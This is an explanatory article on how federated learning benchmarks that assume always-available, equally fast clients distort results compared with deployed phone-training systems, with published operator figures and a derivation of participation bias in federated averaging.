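# Unrealistic client behaviour in federated learning benchmarks and how it distorts results

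## How federated learning works and what a simplified benchmark assumes

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with its owners. The devices or organisations that hold the data, such as phones, hospitals or banks, are called *clients*. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the resulting changes to a central server, which combines them into an improved shared model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the term in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had phones in mind, because what people type and photograph makes good training data and much of it is private. Google has since used the method for next-word prediction in its Gboard keyboard and Apple for its QuickType keyboard, according to *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues,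 2019).

Most federated learning researchers will never run a production system or have access to millions of devices, as Avent and colleagues note, so they simulate. They divide a dataset into pieces, treat each piece as one client's data, and run every client's training on a handful of servers. A benchmark fixes the dataset, the division and the measurements so that methods can be compared fairly. The simulation must also specify when each client is free to train, how fast it works and whether it finishes, none of which has to be specified when training runs on real phones. Many benchmarks have simply assumed that every client is always available, works at the same speed and always finishes.

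### One round of training

Training proceeds in rounds. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) describes the protocol that Google runs on Android phones, and later simulators follow it closely.

A phone checks in with the server when it is idle, charging and on an unmetered network such as Wi-Fi. Tens of thousands of phones may do so within one time window. The server picks a few hundred as the *cohort* for that round and tells the others when to try again. If too few phones check in before a timeout, the server starts with a smaller cohort, or abandons the round if the cohort would be below a minimum that the engineers have set.

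Each phone in the cohort then downloads the current model and a training program and trains on its own data. To avoid disrupting the user, the software aborts training if the phone stops being idle, is unplugged or leaves Wi-Fi. Phones that finish send their updates to the server, which waits until a *reporting deadline* and ignores any that arrive later. If enough updates arrive in time, the server averages them into a new model and the next round begins. Otherwise it abandons the round and leaves the model unchanged.

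A *dropout* is a selected client that fails to return an update because of an interruption, an error or a lost connection. A *straggler* is a client that takes much longer than most to return one. The deadline can turn a straggler into a dropout, as *DisAgg* (2026) explains in a study of secure aggregation, a technique that lets the server see only the sum of the updates. In its example, a tenth of the clients are on slow 3G connections. The server can wait for them and delay everyone, or it can raise the share of missing clients it tolerates to 20% and continue without them. A client that breaks off and one that finishes too late both add nothing to the model in that round, but the late client has also spent energy on a finished update that the server discards.

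Google's server handles both by *over-selection*, choosing more clients than it needs. It typically picks 130% of the target, so with a target of 100 updates, 130 phones start and the first 100 to finish count. This keeps rounds short, but it also means that whether a phone's data count depends partly on its speed, even when nothing fails.

Training a typical cross-device model takes 500 to 10,000 rounds, with 50 to 5,000 devices in each, and lasts one to ten days, according to order-of-magnitude figures from Avent and colleagues. Some systems have no rounds and apply each update as it arrives. Most of the benchmarks discussed here are synchronous, meaning the server waits for updates from a group of devices.

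### The averaging step

The standard way to combine updates is federated averaging, or FedAvg, from McMahan and colleagues. Suppose there are $K$ clients in all. Client $k$ holds $n_k$ training examples, and $n$ is the total over all clients. Write $w$ for the model's parameters and $F_k(w)$ for the model's average loss (its error, by some chosen measure) on client $k$'s examples. The aim is to find the $w$ that minimises

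$$f(w)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{n_k}{n}\,F_k(w).$$

This is the average loss over every example on every client, the same quantity an engineer would minimise if all the data were stored in one place.

In round $t$ the server sends the current parameters $w_t$ to the cohort. Each client copies them, splits its data into batches of $B$ examples, and for each batch $b$ takes a small step that lowers the loss:

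$$w \leftarrow w-\eta\,\nabla \ell(w;b).$$

Here $\ell(w;b)$ is the loss on the batch, $\nabla$ its gradient (the direction in which the loss rises fastest) and $\eta$ the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The client goes through its data $E$ times, which makes about $E\,n_k/B$ steps, and returns its final parameters $w_{t+1}^{k}$. The server then forms the weighted average

$$w_{t+1}=\sum_{k\in R_t}\frac{n_k}{\sum_{j\in R_t} n_j}\;w_{t+1}^{k},$$

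where $R_t$ is the set of clients whose updates arrived in time.

Suppose three clients have 100, 300 and 600 examples. If all three report, their weights are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. If the largest drops out, the other two get 0.25 and 0.75. The weights still sum to 1, and nothing in the result shows that 60% of the cohort's data is missing.

Most of the problems with simplified benchmarks come from how they treat $R_t$. In the original experiments, the server draws a random fraction $C$ of a fixed list of $K$ clients and all of them reply, so $R_t$ is a fair sample of the whole population. In the production version, Bonawitz and colleagues select 130% of the target number of clients and average the first updates to arrive (weighting by the number of batches, which is nearly equivalent to the original weighting). They point out that FedAvg assumes all devices are equally likely to take part and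 to finish, and that their system does not guarantee this.

### Phones, hospitals and the ways clients differ

The protocol above is for *cross-device* training, where the clients are phones or other personal devices. In *cross-silo* training, the clients are organisations, such as a few hospitals that are not allowed to pool their records or banks looking for fraud. Avent and colleagues say a typical cross-silo project has 2 to 100 clients, which are almost always available. The server can identify each client, and clients can keep information between rounds. A cross-device population can reach ten billion clients, but only a fraction are available at any moment. At least 5% of a cohort is expected to fail, and a given phone will probably train only once for a given model.

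What counts as unrealistic depends on the kind of client. *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (Wang, Charles and colleagues, 2021) notes that cross-silo clients are usually in data centres and can all join every round. A benchmark with twenty clients that never go offline is therefore a tolerable model of twenty hospitals, though even hospitals differ in their data and computers, but it is a poor model of Gboard. It can also overstate how well a method works if the method stores information on each client between rounds, because most clients in a large phone population never return to use that information.

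Clients differ in three ways, and papers often call all three "heterogeneity". *Data heterogeneity* covers differences in the amount and kind of data. For example, one person types all day in Spanish, while another types twice a week in English. *Device heterogeneity* covers differences in computing speed, memory and connection. *Behavioural heterogeneity* covers differences in when clients are available and when they drop out. In *Characterizing Impacts of Heterogeneity in Federated Learning upon Large-Scale Smartphone Data*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2020) call device differences hardware heterogeneity and behavioural differences state heterogeneity.

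An experimenter can vary each of these while holding the others fixed. *Robust Federated Learning Under Real-World Client Churn* (2026), for example, changes how the data are distributed across clients, draws the time a client needs per round from a range of about 1 to 60 seconds, and sets availability separately, using artificial pools of clients available 100%, 90% or 50% of the time and a recorded trace for harder conditions. In real populations the three are related. By the step count above, a client with ten times the data needs ten times as long on the same phone. A slow phone trains for longer, so its owner has more time to pick it up before training finishes. Availability can also be correlated with the data. McMahan and colleagues gave the example of American and British English speakers, who charge their phones at different hours. Research on fairness in federated learning has nevertheless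 assumed that availability is unrelated to data. *Robust Synchronisation for Federated Learning in The Face of Correlated Device Failure* (2026) criticises this assumption because it hides the under-representation of some groups.

### The idealised benchmark, stage by stage

Uneven, user-specific data were a central theme of McMahan and colleagues' 2016 paper, and most benchmarks since have included them in some form. McMahan and colleagues also listed availability that depends on the data, and clients that never respond, among the problems of a deployed system, but set these aside as "beyond the scope of the current work". That was a reasonable choice for a first paper, but it became the template for later benchmarks.

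An *idealised benchmark*, in which all clients are always available, never fail and run at one speed, replaces something at every stage of the round:

| Stage | Deployed cross-device system | Idealised benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Check-in | Only phones that are idle, charging and on Wi-Fi | Every client, at every hour |
| Selection | A draw from the phones present, larger than the target | A uniform random draw from the full list, exactly the target number |
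| Local training | Each phone at its own speed, with interruptions | One speed for all, no interruptions |
| Reporting | The server ignores late updates and may abandon the round | Every update arrives, so the deadline has no effect |
| Averaging | Over the updates that arrived in time | Over the whole cohort |
| Measure of progress | Hours or days | Number of rounds |

There was a reason for the assumption in the last row. McMahan and colleagues expected slow uploads to be the main constraint on training and computation to be negligible by comparison, so they counted rounds of communication and reported that FedAvg needed 10 to 100 times fewer of them than the baseline. The number of rounds is a fair measure of time when every round takes about equally long, as it does with identical clients. With real phones, a method that gives each client more work may need fewer rounds but make each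 one longer.

Yang and colleagues specified the idealised setting most exactly, because they needed a baseline for comparison. Every simulated client has a record that shows it as always available, and has the speed and connection of one mid-range phone, the Redmi Note 8. They said that existing studies usually made these assumptions because the researchers had no data on how devices take part. Google had built a working system but had not released its detailed records.

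Some studies relaxed one assumption and kept the rest. According to Yang and colleagues, the client-selection method FedCS drew each client's training time at random from between 5 and 500 seconds but assumed a stable network. FedProx, a variant of FedAvg that lets slower clients do less work, gave its clients random capabilities but left out changes in their availability. A benchmark can therefore be realistic in some respects only, and readers often cannot tell from its description which parts are idealised. In 2019, Avent and colleagues asked researchers to state which aspects of the real setting their simulations capture and which they do not. A few years later, *FedScale Released on GitHub*, by the FedScale benchmark's team, still criticised papers that were unclear about the runtime environment they assumed.

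### What the software supports

The tools are part of the reason. *FedScale* (Lai, Dai and colleagues, 2022) presented a suite that combines federated datasets with recorded phone speeds and *availability traces*, which are records of when a device met the conditions for training. The paper compared the suite with four existing tools: LEAF, a collection of datasets and reference models; TensorFlow Federated, a library for simulated training; and the general frameworks FedML and Flower.

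| Feature, as Lai and colleagues scored it in 2022 | LEAF | TensorFlow Federated | FedML | Flower | FedScale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic differences in client data | Limited | No | Limited | Limited | Yes |
| Differences in device speed | No | No | Limited | Limited | Yes |
| Client availability | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Runs at large scale | No | Yes | Limited | Yes | Yes |
| Estimates real training time | No | No | No | No | Yes |
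| Flexible programming interface | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Lai and colleagues chose the features in the table and built FedScale, the only tool it credits with all of them, so the "limited" marks deserve some caution. The availability row is harder to dispute. They also report that FedScale's results come close to those of the other tools when its behaviour traces are turned off, which suggests that the choice of software affected results almost entirely through what it could simulate, rather than how it trained the model.

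The table is now out of date, and Flower in particular has changed a great deal since. Its current guide, Flower's *Run simulations*, mentions client availability as one of the conditions a user might want to test, and explains how to run thousands of clients in a round by queuing them on limited hardware. It doesn't describe an availability trace or a *virtual clock*, which is a running count of the time that training would have taken on real devices. Every simulated client gets the same allotment of processors, which controls how many clients run at once on the researcher's machine but does not model a phone's speed.

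Flower's default settings are close to the idealised benchmark. In Flower's *Source code for flwr.serverapp.strategy.fedavg* (2025), the server trains on all connected clients unless the user asks for a fraction, then logs any failed replies and averages the rest. Flower measures the length of a run in rounds, three by default, and waits up to 3,600 seconds for replies. Flower's *Changelog* (2026) shows that the default simulation has two clients, down from ten before version 1.32. These are settings for a first try, but changing only the numbers still leaves clients that are always available. To simulate absences, a researcher has to write extra code.

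Much of the newer software can handle missing clients but does not necessarily simulate them. NVIDIA FLARE's *Timeout Troubleshooting Guide* shows how to limit a training round to two hours and how to wait a further 60 seconds once the minimum number of replies has arrived. Together, these settings create a reporting deadline. *Flotilla* (2025), an open-source framework for simulated and real deployments, can keep running when clients drop out or servers fail. In a simulation, such features have no effect unless something makes a client late or absent, and a timeout measured in real time reflects the speed of the researcher's servers. *Emulating Heterogeneous Client Execution in Federated Learning* (2026) finds that frameworks still differ widely in this area and that some leave experimenters to model client differences themselves. The survey *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT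 Systems* (2026) lists specialised tools, including FedScale and FLHetBench, a benchmark for differences in computing power and availability. Researchers can therefore simulate realistic behaviour if they seek out the right tools, but installing a popular framework does not provide it automatically.

### Four errors

A benchmark that leaves out client behaviour can mislead in more than one direction, and evidence for one error is not evidence for another.

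A simplified benchmark can overstate the model's final accuracy because it averages in updates that would never have arrived from real clients. Showing this requires comparing runs that use the same data, model and method and differ only in how the clients behave.

It can also understate training time. If training needs $N$ rounds and round $t$ lasts $d_t$ hours, the total is

$$T=\sum_{t=1}^{N} d_t.$$

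An idealised benchmark can underestimate $N$ because it leaves out lost updates, which slow learning down. It also has no realistic value for $d_t$, which depends on how long the server waits for slow phones. Researchers therefore distinguish *round-to-accuracy*, the number of rounds needed to reach a given accuracy, from *time-to-accuracy*, the hours of deployed training needed to reach it. If a paper reports only round-to-accuracy, readers who take "half the rounds" to mean "half the time" may well get the hours wrong.

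A researcher who only wants to know which of two methods is better can ignore both errors if they affect the methods equally. If realistic clients lower every method's accuracy by three points, the ranking stays the same. The benchmark ranks methods wrongly only when realistic conditions hurt some more than others. Suppose method A reaches the target in 500 rounds and method B in 800, so A looks faster when measured in rounds. If A's heavier local work makes each round take four minutes while B's rounds take two, A needs about 33 hours and B about 27. Most papers in the field exist to show that a new method beats an old one, so a wrong ranking probably does more damage to research than a slightly inflated accuracy figure.

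The fourth error is to understate what a method achieves at scale, which happens when the simulator's capacity is too limited, regardless of how clients behave. Lai and colleagues found that training with hundreds of clients per round gave better results than training with tens, and argued that platforms unable to run large cohorts "under-report" what methods can do. In a small idealised benchmark, using too few clients per round can lower the accuracy score while having every selected client take part raises it. These errors may partly cancel, so the final score could match a deployed system's even if the benchmark does not resemble that system.

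## What deployed systems report about their clients

Companies that train models on customers' phones log which phones check in, how long they work and how often they fail, and a few have published some of these figures. Google was the first, in 2019, when Bonawitz and colleagues described a system with about 10 million daily active phones across several applications. At most about 10,000 phones, or one in a thousand, took part at once. In a mostly American population, the number taking part varied fourfold over 24 hours, because phones are more often idle and charging at night.

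Bonawitz and colleagues report that, on average, between 6% and 10% of participating phones dropped out because of a computation error, a network failure or a change in eligibility, such as an owner unplugging the phone. Dropout was higher by day, when people use their phones, and fewer rounds finished because fewer phones were available. A simulator with one constant dropout rate could match the daily average but miss this difference between day and night. Bonawitz and colleagues call their figures "examples only". The figures come from running a service, not controlled measurement, and depend on the model, the network and the region.

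### Late by design

For one population, Bonawitz and colleagues also counted how individual training sessions ended.

| How the session ended | Sessions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The phone finished and the server accepted its update | 1,116,401 | 75% |
| The phone finished but the server rejected the update as late | 327,478 | 22% |
| An interruption stopped the phone before it finished | 29,771 | 2% |

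The observed 22% of phones that finished too late is about what over-selection would produce even if every phone were fast. Google started 130 phones for every 100 updates it needed, so 30 of every 130 phones (23%) would be surplus if none failed. If interruptions stopped 2%, or about three phones, the other 27 (21%) would finish too late. If Google had started 110 phones for every 100 updates, the late share could not have been much above 9% with the same phones.

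A simulator built from the table counts the same loss twice if it over-selects clients and also gives each one a 22% chance of being late. The share also doesn't show *which* phones were late. Lateness would be random if all phones were identical, but real phones differ in speed, so the server mostly rejects the slow ones and tends to reject the same ones again in later rounds.

The 2% interruption rate is well below the 6–10% average dropout rate. However, the table covers a single population, while the average covers several and includes computation errors and network failures.

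### Eligibility rules decide who is available

*FLINT* (Wang, Kannan and colleagues, 2023) used session logs from LinkedIn's mobile app to estimate how many phones would qualify for federated training, when the company was still considering it. About 70% of devices were on Wi-Fi, 34% had at least 80% battery, and 93% ran an operating system released since September 2019. Only 22% met all three conditions.

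LinkedIn's strictest rule also required the app to be open on the screen, because a phone's operating system may shut down background work. Google instead requires the phone to be idle. Participation peaks at night under Google's rule and follows app use under LinkedIn's, where training has to fit into visits that are often short. In one LinkedIn application, the number of available devices fell as low as 15% of its weekly peak. Availability therefore depends partly on the rule the operator chooses, and a trace recorded under one rule may not represent a system that uses another.

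The 22% also equals the product of the three separate percentages, as it would if having Wi-Fi, a charged battery and a recent phone were independent. They may be independent among LinkedIn's users, or the match may reflect how Wang and colleagues at LinkedIn handled missing data. They had Wi-Fi and battery readings for only some sessions. When they built availability traces for an advertising model, they kept or discarded each session at random, with a probability that depended on the time of day. This preserves the daily pattern but loses any tendency for particular people to be without Wi-Fi week after week, and those are the people a trained model is most likely to miss.

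Another limit of LinkedIn's measurements is that they describe phones that could have trained, so they contain no failed training sessions. The team ran its speed tests on 27 test devices rather than on users' phones, and found that a device that was quick at one task could be slow at another. A single speed figure for each phone therefore does not carry over between models.

### How long clients take

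*Papaya* (Huba, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) reports timings from Meta's system as it trained a next-word prediction model on a population of nearly 100 million Android phones. Up to 10% of clients dropped out, in line with Google's figure. Training times spanned "more than two orders of magnitude". *Learning from straggler clients in federated learning* (Hard, Girgis and colleagues, 2024) puts the range in the same published data at three orders of magnitude.

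When the server waited for all 1,000 clients in a round, the average round lasted 21 times as long as the average client took. In an idealised benchmark, the two times are equal. A round ends only when its slowest client reports, and a large cohort nearly always includes a very slow one. If one client in a thousand takes 21 times the average, a random cohort of 1,000 has a 63% chance of containing at least one such client.

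Large rounds have other problems besides stragglers. Doubling the number of phones training at once from 1,300 to 2,600 cut total training time by only 17% and increased communication by 73%.

Hard and colleagues measured each part of the time separately in a small production model at Google that detects spoken keywords. The model had about 300,000 parameters, and the median client processed about 600 examples.

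| Percentile of clients | Upload (seconds) | Training (seconds) | System overhead (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50th | 5.1 | 26 | 24 |
| 75th | 7.6 | 86 | 33 |
| 95th | 9.6 | 180 | 36 |
| 99th | 15 | 270 | 40 |

Each column is ranked separately, so the times in a row do not add up to any one client's total. Training time varies most. It is ten times as long at the 99th percentile as at the median, compared with three times for uploads and less than twice for fixed overhead, the time spent starting and stopping the job. Uploads took the least time in every row. McMahan and colleagues had expected communication to be the bottleneck when they chose to count rounds. It was not the bottleneck for this model, though uploads would take a larger share of the time with a larger model or less local training. Overhead took about as long as training for a typical client, so a simulator that models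 only computation and communication could leave out much of the time.

Long training times can come from slow phones or from large datasets. In Meta's population, the number of examples per client also spanned about three orders of magnitude, which led Hard and colleagues to suggest that data volume explained most of the spread in training times there. In their own task, they estimated the time per training step, and the 99th percentile was still 5 to 10 times the median. Both causes contribute, so a benchmark that varies only one will put the wrong clients among the stragglers. Hard and colleagues used these observations to simulate client delay.

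### The phones that never contribute

Dropout rates describe single sessions, but a model trains for thousands of rounds, so a phone that fails once could still contribute later. Google's latest figures show that most available phones never contributed over a whole training run. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports on the training of a Japanese language model for Gboard over 38 days and 3,000 rounds, with 6,500 phones per round. In that time, 35.5 million phones were available at least once, meaning on Wi-Fi, plugged in and sufficiently charged. Only 8.5 million of them, or 24%, contributed. Another 20.5 million never received any work from the server, and 6.5 million received work at least once but were always interrupted before finishing.

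Some phones would miss out under any system, because 3,000 rounds of 6,500 make only 19.5 million places. Under the idealised benchmark's uniform random draw, the expected number of different phones is

$$35.5\times\left(1-e^{-19.5/35.5}\right)\approx 15\text{ million}.$$

The real system reached little more than half of that, even though Google's practice was to bar a phone from contributing again for a set period, such as six days. Phones had a better chance of selection if they were available more often, or at hours when fewer others were. This is *participation bias*, in which clients' updates have unequal chances of reaching the model. Some phones probably had no suitable data, which may explain part of the gap. But even if only 20 million had suitable data, uniform draws would have reached about 12 million.

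Interruptions are also more frequent than in the older figures. Each of the 6.5 million phones that never finished had at least one failed session. If every round aggregated its full 6,500 updates, there was at least one interruption for every three aggregated updates, compared with one for every 37 in the 2019 session table. We can't conclude that phones have become less reliable, because the two populations trained different models several years apart, but the gap is large enough that a simulator's dropout rate should not be based on the 2019 paper alone.

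### Moving the training off the phone

Google reported these figures to explain why it had replaced the system. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) describes training across phones as "often possible but seldom easy". Much of the trouble arose when the server had to wait for a group of phones and then decide whether to go ahead. Waiting phones are more likely to drop out, and a small change in a time limit or minimum cohort size can suddenly make many rounds fail. The phones' limited memory and computing power also kept models small.

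In the new system, a phone encrypts its training data and uploads it once. Training then happens inside *trusted execution environments*, which are sealed areas of a server's processor designed so that even the company running the server cannot read their contents. The phone releases its data only for programs on a published list. For the Japanese model, Google collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used all of them. Interruptions rarely caused phones to fail, because preparing an upload takes far less work than training. Most available phones that did not upload had no suitable data.

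This makes the idealised benchmark the more realistic one. Once clients have uploaded their data, the server can draw from a complete list, every client on it is available at any hour, and a phone's speed no longer matters. These conditions match the benchmark's assumptions, except that Google adds noise for privacy. Client behaviour still determines which clients get onto the list. A phone that is never on Wi-Fi while charging cannot upload, and one that uploads after training begins is too late for that model. Google cannot wait indefinitely for uploads because the keys that unlock the data expire. With a 30-day limit, more days spent collecting uploads leave fewer for training.

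Moving only the averaging step into secure hardware would not remove the bias towards phones that are online. Daly and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that phones in such a design still have to be online to compute their updates.

Other operators still train on the device. *Private Federated Learning In Real World Application* (Ji, Bandyopadhyay et al., 2025) describes how Apple trained a model this way to choose which app should handle a request to its virtual assistant. Simulating phones realistically is therefore still useful, but it no longer represents all of Google's keyboard training, which inspired much of the field.

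### Whether the model suffers

Google's early experience suggested that its models were not made worse by the large numbers of phones missing from training. A 2019 paper by Bonawitz and colleagues acknowledged several sources of bias. In some countries most people rarely have access to an unmetered connection, and the software ran only on phones with recent versions of Android and at least 2 gigabytes of memory. Before releasing a model, Google compared it with alternatives in live A/B tests, which give different versions to different groups of users and measure the results. Bonawitz and colleagues argued that these tests would have revealed an inferior model caused by bias, and so far they had not found bias to be a problem in practice. They added that this was "likely application and population dependent" and called for more measurement.

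A/B tests deserve weight because they measure what the operator cares about on people using the product, who can include many whose phones never trained the model. Google's federated next-word model learned from an incomplete set of real users, yet in live tests it beat both the older word-counting model and a neural network trained in a data centre on substitute text.

However, the comparison was with the models Google could otherwise have used. A federated model can beat all of them and still be worse than it would have been if every phone had taken part. An average over all users can also hide worse performance for a small group.

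Meta's live runs came closer to isolating the effect. Huba and colleagues trained the same language model with and without 30% over-selection and compared the results after one million client updates. They also ran their asynchronous system, which has no rounds. The scores are perplexities, which are lower when a model predicts text better.

| Live training run | All clients | Clients at the 75th percentile of data volume | Clients at the 99th percentile | Hours |
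|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds, waiting for every client | 68.38 | 66.64 | 47.82 | 130.60 |
| Rounds, with over-selection | 72.97 | 73.10 | 73.24 | 18.63 |
| Asynchronous | 57.32 | 55.71 | 38.51 | 18.28 |

Over-selection made training seven times faster but raised perplexity by 7% overall and by 53% for the clients with the most data. Those clients take longest to train, so the server leaves them out most often. Their perplexity rose this much even though the overall mix of participants barely changed, with a maximum gap of 6.6 percentage points between the two cumulative distributions.

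The asynchronous run led partly because it updated the model far more often. When Huba and colleagues made it average as many client updates into each new model as the over-selected run did, its training loss after ten hours was still 3.4% lower, which they attribute to avoiding the bias. The two systems also differ in other ways, such as how they weight updates based on an old version of the model, so this result is weaker evidence than the comparison between the two runs with rounds.

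Meta's result is a reason not to read Google's 2019 statement as a general assurance, but the two are compatible because Google asked whether a model was good enough to release, while Meta asked whether a different set of clients would have produced a better one. A model with 7% higher perplexity could still pass an A/B test against an older product, particularly if the drop in quality mostly affected the heaviest users.

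The run that waited for every selected client was still biased, because Meta limited each client's training time to four minutes, some clients dropped out, and phones that never met the conditions were absent from all three runs. Hard and colleagues think it quite likely that slow phones also check in less often. Meta's experiment therefore measures only the harm from over-selection, and the harm from all missing clients could be larger.

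A test of Google's newer system left open whether broader participation helps. In an A/B test with 3.5 million devices in each group, Daly and colleagues found in 2026 that an English model trained on secure servers was neither better nor worse than the existing one on measures such as typing speed. But the new model's privacy budget, which limits how much a model can reveal about any one person, was only a third as large. Tighter privacy usually reduces accuracy, so broader participation may have helped enough to offset that loss, or it may not have helped at all.

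Apple's trial cannot settle the matter either. Ji and colleagues tested their model on about 15 million devices for two weeks, comparing it with an older model trained on older server data. The share of tasks the assistant completed rose by 0.07%, and it asked users to choose between apps 15.6% less often. The researchers attribute the improvement mainly to changes in users' behaviour that the older model did not capture. They report no dropout rates or training times, and the paper gives only the placeholder "ABSOLUTE NUMBER" for the number of devices with usable data.

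No operator in this group has published a matching run with ideal clients, and for training on phones it is hard to see how one could. No operator can keep millions of phones on Wi-Fi for a month, and the data needed to simulate such a run never leaves the phones. Changing the rules for half the phones in a live system would not be a clean experiment either. Daly and colleagues noted in 2024 that phones in a synchronous system depend on one another, so a change to one group can affect the other, which violates an assumption of A/B tests.

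Google's engineers could make a closer comparison using the 17.8 million uploads on its secure servers. They could train one model on all of the uploads and another, with the same privacy settings, on only the uploads from phones that the old system would have reached. The 2026 paper does not report this comparison.

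## Why missing clients change the model that is learned

Even without such a comparison, the averaging formula shows how missing updates affect a model. The number of missing clients matters less than whether their data differ from the data of the clients that report.

### The loss that training minimises

Let $p_k$ be the probability that client $k$'s update arrives in a given round. For that to happen, the client must be available, be selected by the server and finish in time.

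Assume that local steps are small and that every client takes the same number of them, $s$. The gradient then hardly changes while a client trains, so the client returns approximately $w_t-\eta s\nabla F_k(w_t)$. Averaging the updates that arrive gives

$$w_{t+1}\approx w_t-\eta s\,\frac{\sum_{k\in R_t} n_k\nabla F_k(w_t)}{\sum_{j\in R_t} n_j}.$$

Assume also that the cohort is large. Both sums are then close to their expected values, in which client $k$ counts with weight $p_k n_k$, and the step becomes

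$$w_{t+1}\approx w_t-\eta s\,\nabla f_p(w_t),\qquad f_p(w)=\frac{\sum_k p_k n_k F_k(w)}{\sum_j p_j n_j}.$$

This is ordinary gradient descent on a participation-weighted loss $f_p$, whereas the intended loss $f$ weights clients by $n_k$ alone. If every client has the same $p_k$, then $p_k$ cancels and the two losses are identical. Otherwise, training moves the model towards the minimum of $f_p$ rather than that of $f$, and training for longer does not correct this.

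*Efficient Federated Learning against Heterogeneous and Non-stationary Client Unavailability* (2024) gives the same formula for clients that should count equally. *Federated Learning under Heterogeneous and Correlated Client Availability* (2023) proves, under its assumptions, that training converges to the minimum of a biased loss, which depends on the clients' availability and the weights the server uses.

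In standard FedAvg, clients with more data take more steps, which breaks the equal-steps assumption. These clients therefore have extra influence even when every update arrives, and $f_p$ does not include this effect.

### Two groups with different arrival rates

Suppose clients are split evenly between groups A and B, and all hold the same amount of data. The loss is $\tfrac12(w-0)^2$ for A and $\tfrac12(w-10)^2$ for B. The intended loss is the average of the two, which has its minimum of 12.5 at $w=5$.

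Now let A's updates arrive with probability 0.9 and B's with probability 0.3. The weights become $0.9/1.2=0.75$ and $0.3/1.2=0.25$. The minimum of $f_p$ is where

$$0.75\,w+0.25\,(w-10)=0,$$

so the model settles at $w=2.5$. The average loss there is 15.625, which is 3.125 above its minimum. Group B bears the whole cost: its loss rises from 12.5 to 28.125, while group A's falls to 3.125.

| Arrival rate, group A | Arrival rate, group B | Average rate | Model settles at | Average loss above its minimum |
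|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 3.125 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2.5 | 3.125 |
| 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.9 | 4.72 | 0.04 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 12.5 |

Two of these populations have the same average arrival rate, 0.6, but only one is biased. A simulator that matches only an operator's average dropout rate could reproduce either. Small differences in arrival rates add little loss, because the extra loss grows with the square of the shift. For example, a population with 10% dropout and arrival rates of 0.95 and 0.85 has almost no extra loss.

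Ordinary monitoring can miss this bias. If the server measures loss only on the clients that report, it computes $f_p$, which is 9.375 at the biased optimum $w=2.5$ and 12.5 at the intended optimum $w=5$, so the intended optimum looks worse. To detect the bias, a benchmark has to test the model on every client's data, including data from clients whose updates never arrived.

The bias can be larger with small cohorts. If each group has only one client, the model settles at about 1.8 on average, because the client that reports more often is frequently the only one to report and then gets all the weight. *Empowering Federated Learning with Implicit Gossiping* (2024) plots a case with two clients whose optima are 0 and 100. One client reports half the time, and the other's rate varies from 0 to 1. FedAvg's expected result is correct only when the two rates are equal. *Convergence of Agnostic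 Federated Averaging* (2025) identifies the problem that plain FedAvg solves when the number of reporting clients varies at random, and proves that FedAvg converges for convex losses (those with no separate local minima).

### Random dropout is the milder problem

When clients hold equal amounts of data, the gap between the two losses is

$$f_p(w)-f(w)=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}\big(p_k,F_k(w)\big)}{\bar p},$$

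where the covariance is taken across clients and $\bar p$ is the average arrival rate. If arrival rates are unrelated to the data, the covariance is close to zero in a large population and the minimum stays where it was.

Random dropout still makes training noisier and slower. With both rates at 0.6, a cohort of 100 returns about 60 updates, and group B's share of them varies by chance. A single round typically pulls the model towards a point about 0.4 away from 5. These errors fall on both sides of 5 and cancel over many rounds, whereas with rates of 0.9 and 0.3 nearly all of them fall on the same side.

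A benchmark that drops a random 30% of clients from each round tests how well a method handles fewer updates, which is the milder problem. A method that leaves out half the population whenever their phones are busy could still pass.

"Correlated dropout" can mean that dropout depends on clients' data, or only that devices fail together. When a Wi-Fi router breaks, every phone connected to it drops out at once. If all phones are equally likely to drop out this way over the whole run, and their routers are unrelated to their data, rounds become much noisier but the phones still have equal weight in the long run. Participation can also depend on earlier rounds, as when Google bars a phone from contributing again for several days. *Debiasing Federated Learning with Correlated Client Participation* (2024) gives a three-client example of correlated participation in which FedAvg remains biased however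 long it trains.

### How a deadline links dropout to data

A reporting deadline can make dropout depend on data even if no phone ever fails. *Robust Synchronisation for Federated Learning in The Face of Correlated Device Failure* defines availability as the probability that a device finishes computing and communicating within a time limit. Using the step count for FedAvg, that probability is

$$p_k=\Pr\!\left(c_k\,\frac{E\,n_k}{B}+u_k\le D\right),$$

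where $c_k$ is the time per training step, $u_k$ covers uploads and other delays, and $D$ is the deadline. More data means more steps, so $p_k$ falls as $n_k$ rises.

Suppose a third of phones process 10 examples a second, a third process 5 and a third process 2, regardless of how much data they hold. In four minutes they can process 2,400, 1,200 and 480 examples. A client with 400 examples always finishes if other delays are negligible. One with 2,000 finishes only if it is one of the fastest phones, and one with 3,000 never does. If half the clients hold 400 examples and half hold 2,000, the larger clients should have 83% of the weight but get 63%.

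Over-selection has the same effect, except that the cutoff comes when enough updates have arrived. This fits Meta's finding that over-selection did the most harm to users with the most data.

A benchmark can reproduce this effect without an availability trace if it sets a deadline and makes each client's training time grow with the amount of data the client holds. Drawing training times at random, regardless of data size, would remove the effect.

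### Day and night

Even if two groups of clients report equally often, they can distort the model by reporting at different times. *Semi-Cyclic Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Eichner, Koren and colleagues, 2019) studies this for phones that train mostly at night, so that users in distant time zones take turns.

In the two-group example, suppose A trains for 50 rounds by day and B for 50 rounds by night, and each round moves the model a tenth of the way to the current group's optimum. The model ends each day near 0 and each night near 10. At either point the average loss is about 12 above its minimum, although we would expect a model at 5 from the equal arrival rates. If each round moves the model only a thousandth of the way, it settles between 4.9 and 5.1 but takes far longer to get there.

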